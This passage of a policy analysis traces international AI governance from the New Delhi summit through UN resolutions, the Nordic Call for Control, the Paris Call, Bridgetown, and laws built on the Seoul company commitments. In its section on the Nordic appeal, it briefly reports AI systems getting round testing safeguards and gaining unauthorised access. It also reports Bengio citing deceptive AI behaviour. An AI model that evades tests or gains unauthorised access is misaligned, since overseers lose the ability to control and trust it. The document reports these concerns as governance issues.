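Supporters of the New Delhi summit argue that it broadened the debate. Singh and colleagues argue that earlier summits had mostly asked how to govern frontier models, a question for the few countries that build them. India asked how AI could reach people poorly served by existing technology, who controls the computing power and data behind it, and whether rules written by the leading developers' home countries might entrench their lead. DFRLab criticizes the declaration's gaps but calls the emphasis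 on health, farming, education and livelihoods a useful corrective to a debate focused on existential risks or on competition between companies.

Each entry in the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection, records what an AI tool achieved, who funded or supported it, and what another country would need to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. Courts in African countries that share India's common law tradition are now trying it, which its modest cost makes easier. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will go out of date without permanent staff and funding, and suggest including projects that failed.

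Some of the wider agenda also bears on safety. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in a language its developers hardly tested. In New Delhi, 13 AI developers promised to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The proposed AI Safety Commons was meant to let countries without their own laboratories evaluate the systems they buy.

The defence would be stronger if governments had promised more on access than on risk. In the declaration, no government commits to providing money, computing power or training places. The biodiversity and environmental treaties attracted poorer countries with assistance reserved for them, whereas this declaration only takes note of the charter on sharing AI resources, which just 25 countries and organisations endorsed directly. The large sums announced during the summit, including $110 billion from the Indian company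 Reliance, were business investments, not commitments in the declaration. DGA Group found that the EU also withheld support from some of the summit's initiatives because it thought they duplicated work at the UN.

The New Delhi summit's wider agenda did not bring everyone in. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note that the summit was the first in the series open to people without an invitation and recorded 600,000 participants. But its dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions while company heads took part. Alanoca and Okolo see the summit as continuing the shift that began in Paris, away from safety and governance and towards innovation and national champions.

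### Institutes, a network and a report

The declarations grew weaker, but some institutions that governments created alongside them survived. At Bletchley, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a task force set up earlier in 2023 and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The United States, Singapore, the EU and others set up comparable bodies. Singh and colleagues call this the "Bletchley effect", although the declaration does not mention institutes and commits its signers only to "developing relevant public sector capability". Each government acted on its own authority and paid from its own budget, so it did not need other countries to agree on wording.

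These bodies have survived partly by changing. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency. According to Singh and colleagues, the institutes now concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and less on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus allowed the testing of dangerous models to continue while "safety" was disappearing from the summit texts, but it leaves out harms that the Bletchley signers had included, such as unfairness.

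The institutes' international network began as one sentence in an annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in March 2026 Brookings reported that the renamed American centre was still convening it. The commitment was weakly worded, but it succeeded because the signers were few, had institutes or planned to create them, and could start without a treaty or a budget vote. Singh and colleagues note that evaluating models is expensive and want the next summit to discuss an independent body for countries that cannot afford to do it themselves.

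The International AI Safety Report, which the Seoul ministers had asked for, has come out in full twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the nations at Bletchley mandated the series, that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and that the experts had full discretion over its content. This freedom protects the findings from the kind of editing that removed "risk" from the New Delhi text, but it also means that no government has to accept them.

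The 2026 edition discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with tests and commitments by developers to act if a model crosses a threshold. Scientists are therefore still giving advice on the subject that the Seoul ministers dropped. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi, where governments adopted a declaration that does not mention it.

Britain commissions the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advise the chair. A summary by the policy institute IISD lists China among those countries but not the United States, which had supported the first edition. The United States belongs to the network of institutes, but China has never been a member. Neither body includes both countries, though both signed the warning at Bletchley and their companies build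 most of the models it concerned.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that.

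## AI at the United Nations and in smaller groups of states

Governments have also written about AI outside the summits. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a say, has adopted resolutions on AI since 2024. In the autumn of 2026, smaller groups of governments published their own statements, one of them together with AI companies. The UN resolutions began with nearly universal support but contain little about keeping frontier models under control. The smaller groups' statements deal with control directly, but neither the United States nor China is on the published lists of signers.

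### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 states, including China, sponsored it. It covers only non-military AI. In its firmest sentence, states call on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

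That sentence names an actor and an act and, like the cyber norms, applies at all times, but nobody checks compliance. It is also fairly shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, because human rights law already prohibits much of what it covers. On testing, states only encourage one another to find and reduce risks before a system goes into use. The resolution does not cover models that evade their operators.

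In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI, again without a vote and with American support. That September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital policy, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. At the last moment Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the whole package without a vote. Under a strict consensus rule, Russia could have stopped the text, much as Iran has held up the working group on biological weapons.

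In the compact, states committed to setting up an independent scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN. They left the panel's size, its budget and all dates to later negotiations, and asked the General Assembly's president to appoint two diplomats to lead them. This mandate worked better than the Tunis Agenda's promise of "enhanced cooperation", probably because it was clear what the negotiations had to produce.

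### Forty experts and a two-day meeting

The Assembly completed the mandate on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, again limited to non-military AI.

| Question | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 40 experts, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly for three years | Governments and other interested groups, under two co-chairs |
| What they do | Write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
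| By when | Before each Dialogue | July 2026 in Geneva, then 2027 in New York |
| Who checks | The Assembly, which hears from the panel's co-chairs | Nobody; the co-chairs publish a summary |

Like the founding clauses of the Internet Governance Forum, these clauses do well on the four questions but secure only a meeting and a report. Safe AI is among the Dialogue's topics, but its stated purpose, according to the wording quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and close digital divides.

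The United States had stopped supporting the panel by the time the Assembly voted on its members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour. The panel includes both American and Chinese scientists, because its members serve in a personal capacity. If the Assembly had needed consensus on the names, one objection could have blocked the appointments.

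### What the panel and the Dialogue produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also says that governments need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and is much broader than the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

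Bengio went further in a statement that accompanied the report, reproduced in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Citing growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, Bengio said there is currently no scientific way to guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. This is close to the warning that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, but it comes from a scientist whom the Assembly appointed, and no government has to agree with it.

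The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

The co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity. According to a report by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, Tammsaar described the Dialogue as having three phases: preparation, the meeting itself, and a co-chairs' summary with follow-up. The written result is therefore a summary by two ambassadors. Delegations did not have to approve it, so they could not remove sentences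 from it and are not committed to its contents.

The recurring themes CADE lists include infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, cooperation with groups outside government, and gaps between countries in access to AI. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include the control of frontier models. The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for financing and measurable progress on promises that states had already made. In the Global Digital Compact, states had requested only options for voluntary funding, which did little for the Digital Solidarity Fund after 2005.

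Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers the Dialogue alongside other meetings in the summer of 2026, including the G7 summit at Evian, where members discussed child safety, supply chains and sharing information on incidents. The United States and China had backed each other's resolutions in 2024, but by that summer China supported the UN process and the United States opposed it.

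### Autonomous weapons after thirteen years of talks

The Assembly's resolutions leave out military AI. Since 2013, states have separately discussed one part of it, autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention, and its members make decisions by consensus.

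In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Since 2023 a group of experts has had the task of formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, supporters of a treaty and supporters of a voluntary code could work on the same document.

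On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, but governments again left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

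By the four questions, the decision has an actor, an act and a deadline, and the two-year limit is much tighter than the American proposal. The decision secures a draft, but the final text will still need consensus, so any of the countries that build these weapons can hold it up or insist on a voluntary version. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. On 24 November, three days after the Geneva decision, he repeated the call to launch negotiations on one urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

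The General Assembly could take over the subject of autonomous weapons by majority vote, as it did with cybercrime. Its 2024 resolution calling for more talks on them passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The drawback, familiar from the biological weapons talks, is that a treaty Russia and the United States refused to join would not bind two of the armies it was most meant to restrain.

Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI. In the same speech to the Security Council, Guterres raised algorithms that help choose targets and the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems. The UN's scientific panel cannot examine either, because its mandate covers only civilian AI.

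### A call for control from twenty countries

The first small-group text came from the Nordic countries. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a one-page appeal on 21 September 2026, during the UN's annual leaders' week in New York. Its full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signers write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they ask three groups to act.

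| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Companies | Develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators sufficient access |
| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help all regions obtain expertise and trusted evaluation |
| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" |

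The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", so crossing a threshold would have a consequence. The Seoul ministers promised in 2024 to work on such thresholds and then dropped the subject. But the appeal uses the weak verb "explore", and it neither sets a threshold nor assigns anyone to define one.

The strongest word in the appeal is "mandatory," but the sentence does not quite support it. Testing becomes mandatory when a government requires it, and the signers address their request to companies. They do not promise to pass a law requiring testing, although nearly all of them lead governments that could propose one. The appeal sets no deadline. It describes what a safety regime would need more completely than anything the AI summits produced, but it contains no operative commitment by its signers.

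The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. They included two from Finland, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later there were 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

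### The Paris Call and its changing list of signers

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which states, companies and research groups could all sign. It came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, where President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

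Canada and the Netherlands published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine states. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil society groups. Neither government explains the differences. Britain's account of the meeting, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing anything.

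The wording also differs slightly between copies. In the Canadian copy, participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The official French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "and verification", as does the Dutch copy. Canada's copy is time-stamped about an hour before France's, so "verification" may have been a late addition. It appears only in the introduction, not in the promises that follow.

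Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Nordic appeal in September but later signed the Paris text. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain signed the Nordic appeal but, as of 10 November, had not signed the Paris text. Five states are on both lists: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

### The Paris promises, sentence by sentence

The Paris Call has three headings, on evaluation, responsibility and sharing information. No sentence under them contains a date, so the table below leaves out the third of the four questions. The table follows the order of the Dutch copy.

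| Promise | Who acts | Verb | Qualifier | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "committed to establishing" | "building on existing frameworks" | Nobody |
| Technical standards and tools for that framework | Nobody named | "would be supported by" | The conditional "would" | Nobody |
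| Closer technical cooperation, with a role for the network of AI institutes | All signers | "committed to reinforcing" | The network's role is one it "can play" | Nobody |
| Publication of evaluation findings in a standard format, and a shared public repository | All signers | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the contents "could encompass" test methods and results | Readers, in part |
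| Compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life | All signers | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised | Those authorities and outside evaluators |
| Laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | None | Nobody |
| Disclosure of a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | None | Nobody |
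| Support for evaluation by independent experts | Developers | "commit to", governing "support" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" | Nobody checks whether a developer lets evaluators in |
| Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Developers | "commit to implement" | Operations "within their control" | Nobody |
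| Dealing with the removal of safeguards from a model | Developers | "acknowledge" | While keeping the benefits of open-weight models | Nobody |
| Constant monitoring, internal attack tests and protected reporting lines | Developers | "recognize the importance" | None | Nobody |
| A clear governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | "committed to working on" | None | An overseer, not specified |
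| Sharing information on serious incidents | All signers | "recognize the value" | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Nobody |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Concerns must have "reasonable grounds" | Nobody |

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is among the strongest because it is clear who must act and what they must do. It also covers training and internal use, when outsiders know least about a model. The limit to operations "within their control" is hard to avoid, since a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot switch off other people's copies. Several signers publish weights, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. The promise doesn't require a company to test its mechanism or show it to anyone, and it doesn't specify when the company should use the mechanism.

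The promise on outside evaluation is weaker than it looks. The Paris Call uses "appropriate" as a qualifier less often than the Bletchley Declaration did, but the sentence containing this promise uses it twice. A developer may decide whether evaluation is appropriate and proportionate. Evaluation must also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep the promise by doing what it already does. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the promise's depth is close to zero. One can only suspect that developers asked for these words, because no earlier draft appears to be public.

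The signers' strongest commitment is on safety standards, where they promise "strict compliance" under the oversight of national authorities. What this requires depends on which authority has jurisdiction. The promise repeats an existing legal duty in countries with detailed rules on frontier models, and requires nothing where the authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

The promise to share information is weaker in the text than in its heading. In the heading, governments, researchers and developers commit to exchanging information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. The next sentence describes rapid alert systems as "essential" but assigns nobody to build them. In the last sentence, signers only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Macron wrote on the day that all participants had made commitments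 on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. The heading supports that description, but the text below it does not.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French research group on AI safety, objected within a day. According to Stanciuc, the group said the text lacked teeth, and the declaration contains no shared risk limits. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped to organise an international appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do. The Paris Call does not set such red lines. Its signers name the dangers to evaluate, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but they do not specify a result that should stop a company from training or releasing a model.

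None of the signers appears to have answered CeSIA publicly. They could point to the safety promises companies made in Seoul, which the Paris Call cites as groundwork. That would only partly answer CeSIA, because each company sets its own limits under those promises, so the limits are not shared and a company can change them. The signers could also argue that the evaluation framework has to come first, since a common limit means little until laboratories measure capabilities in the same way. That is a fair reason to start with the framework, but the text includes no date for it and no promise that limits will follow.

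On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that holds policy conferences, drafted them after King Charles III had invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. Google's absence from the Paris list therefore does not mean that it refuses to sign anything on safety. But if companies can choose among several declarations, each can pick the one that suits it.

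### Stronger subjects without the two main powers

| | General Assembly texts, 2024 and 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | UN members, without a vote | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November |
| United States | Drafted the first resolution; opposed the panel's appointment in 2026 | Not signed | Attended, not signed |
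| China | Supported them | Not signed | Not signed |
| Human control of frontier models | Hardly mentioned | The main subject | One of the risks to evaluate |
| Testing before release | Encouraged | Called for as "mandatory" | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | For the panel and the Dialogue | None | None |

The smaller groups wrote about a harder subject, but their commitments are no more exact, although the trade-off between breadth and depth would predict deeper ones. The most precise clauses in the table are in the UN resolution of August 2025, which specifies 40 experts and fixed meetings, and they concern procedure. Governments in the smaller groups could name the danger because no reluctant state had to agree. They still avoided dates, inspections and limits, so the reluctance of other governments cannot be the only reason AI declarations are weak. Some of the weakness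 comes from the willing states, and in Paris perhaps from the companies.

Whether such texts can cover the risk without the United States and China depends partly on who else signs. Both governments are what Underdal calls pivotal parties, because most developers of frontier models work under their laws. The Paris Call partly avoids this problem because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it themselves. A promise about shutdown mechanisms therefore applies to laboratories in California that no European government could inspect. The biological weapons protocol had no such option, because visits to American sites needed the US government's consent. But a company's managers can abandon its promise whenever they want, and a competitor that did not sign can gain from ignoring it.

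Governments that signed can also require tests before a model is sold in their own markets, much as Kenya requires a risk assessment before genetically modified seed is imported. This helps against dangerous products that are sold openly. It does little about the incidents that the Nordic appeal describes, in which systems get around a test's safeguards, because those can happen inside a laboratory before anything is for sale. Border controls also fail when a developer outside the group publishes a model's weights, because anyone in a signatory country can then download them.

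A limited declaration can still help later work. The network of AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit now develops the evaluation methods that the Paris signers want to build on. If the signers publish their findings in one format, developers elsewhere may adopt it for convenience, and governments would then know more about frontier models. This would not let any of them stop a training run in the United States or China, so a declaration without those two governments leaves most of the risk from such runs unchanged.

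### Bridgetown and a request for a framework within a year

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended on 23 November with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although the call is named for AI safety, its main request, as Xinhua describes it, is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

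The participants supported both access to AI and safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that those present had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI models run, to give countries a basic level of computing power. Nine months earlier, governments had kept language on access in the New Delhi declaration but dropped language on control. The Bridgetown meeting suggests that developing countries did not require that choice, although its call to action on investment leaves others to find the money.

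At the close of the summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the proposed framework as globally inclusive. The request answers all four questions in outline, since it includes an actor, an act, a date and a check. None of the declarations on frontier AI includes all four. But it is one official's request, and no government has accepted it. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it for almost all of the year allowed.

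Guterres gave some of the detail in his speech to the Security Council the next day. He said states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks demand. Xinhua reports that, in his view, the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. The United States, which has a veto in the Council, had voted against the appointment of the UN's own panel nine months earlier.

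Two meetings in 2027 could take up the request. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May, but its mandate allows only discussion. Britain will also chair that year's G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of brokering a global AI agreement there, according to Stanciuc. By 9 November, 10 Downing Street described the aim as advancing "work on international AI standards", with AI at the top of the agenda.

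## How voluntary AI commitments entered law

Several companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 had made similar promises before. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The European Union, California and New York have since written much of what the companies promised into law. The most demanding promise, to hold back a model that a company could not make safe enough, has mostly stayed voluntary, and several companies have weakened it in their own policies.

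### What sixteen companies promised

The signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is a Chinese company, but China's government did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses. Under them, each company would do the following:

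- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model had crossed them;
- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting all this out, before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

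These promises do better on the four questions than anything governments signed at the summits, because they specify which companies will act, several things they will do and a date. The check on compliance is weaker, since companies would report publicly on their own progress and explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part. Each company also judged for itself whether a model had crossed its thresholds.

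### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul announcement. Naver followed in June 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI issued a draft that it finalised in August. These are ten of the sixteen companies in the Seoul announcement.

In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, included no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that joined the commitments later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

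The rush of company frameworks in February 2025 is fairly good evidence that the deadline changed what companies did. Each company could write its framework alone, but the ministers who had promised proposals on thresholds had to work together, and they produced none.

Reviewers have been less impressed by the contents of the safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that most signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for unidentified risks. The median score for measures against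 loss of control was 6%.

The scoring criteria are strict, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from measures that at least one company has already agreed to take.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Its panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave F to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after the Seoul summit.

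### The promises beside the laws

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, including foreign companies that sell in the Union. It has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In July 2025 independent experts appointed by the Commission completed a Code of Practice. A company can sign it to show that it is meeting the Act's requirements, or show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

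California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. In both states, the main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

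| Seoul promise | EU Act and Code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Code signers give theirs to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary | Duty to publish it and follow it | Duty to publish it and follow it |
| Assess risks before release | Duty to evaluate models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Duty to publish a summary of the assessments | Much as in California |
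| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Code signers set their own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Do not develop or deploy above the threshold | Code signers proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable; the Commission can order a model's withdrawal | None | In the bill of June 2025; removed by the amendments |
| Give public reasons for changes | Code signers explain changes to the AI Office | Duty to publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Much as in California |
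| "Work toward information sharing" | Duty to report serious incidents; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Duty to report within 72 hours |

Incident reporting gained the most force. It was barely a promise in Seoul, but the law now sets a deadline of hours or days and designates an authority to receive the reports. Publication also became a firmer obligation, at least in the two American states. Companies must also have a risk threshold, but no legislature set one, and each company still decides its own.

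The laws also differ in how much they require beyond paperwork. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and reduce the risks they find, while California requires them to describe how they do these things and follow that description. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Among them, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

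| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

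A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The European fine matters only if the Commission is willing to impose it on American companies, and Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks such enforcement is politically fragile. The state laws are at risk because members of Congress have tried to override state rules on AI, though they had not succeeded by the end of September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

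### The promise not to deploy

Legislators in California and New York tried to turn the last of the Seoul promises on risk thresholds into a ban. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The legislature passed it in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which was also written by SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, has no such ban. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included nearly the same ban, with fines of up to $30 million, but the amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated removed it.

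Lobbying is only part of the explanation. To enforce a ban on release, a state must show a court how much risk is unreasonable and that a given model exceeds it, and both are hard given the state of evaluation science. A duty to publish a document is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether it exists.

European rules kept more of the promise. Signers of the Code may go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise must restrict, delay or withdraw it. But the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or recall a model under the Act, and can fine one that refuses.

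The US government has stopped a release without any such law. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The department later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol. Export controls therefore gave a willing government a legal way to act, but they were designed to keep technology from foreigners and had no published threshold that companies could plan for.

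### Companies that rewrote their frameworks

While legislators were dropping the promise, some companies were loosening it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and removed its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but now says it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind's third version replaced the names of the three bodies that oversee safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". It also let the company consider how little risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

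OpenAI made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made the most discussed change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version adds regular risk reports with outside review, and Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent.

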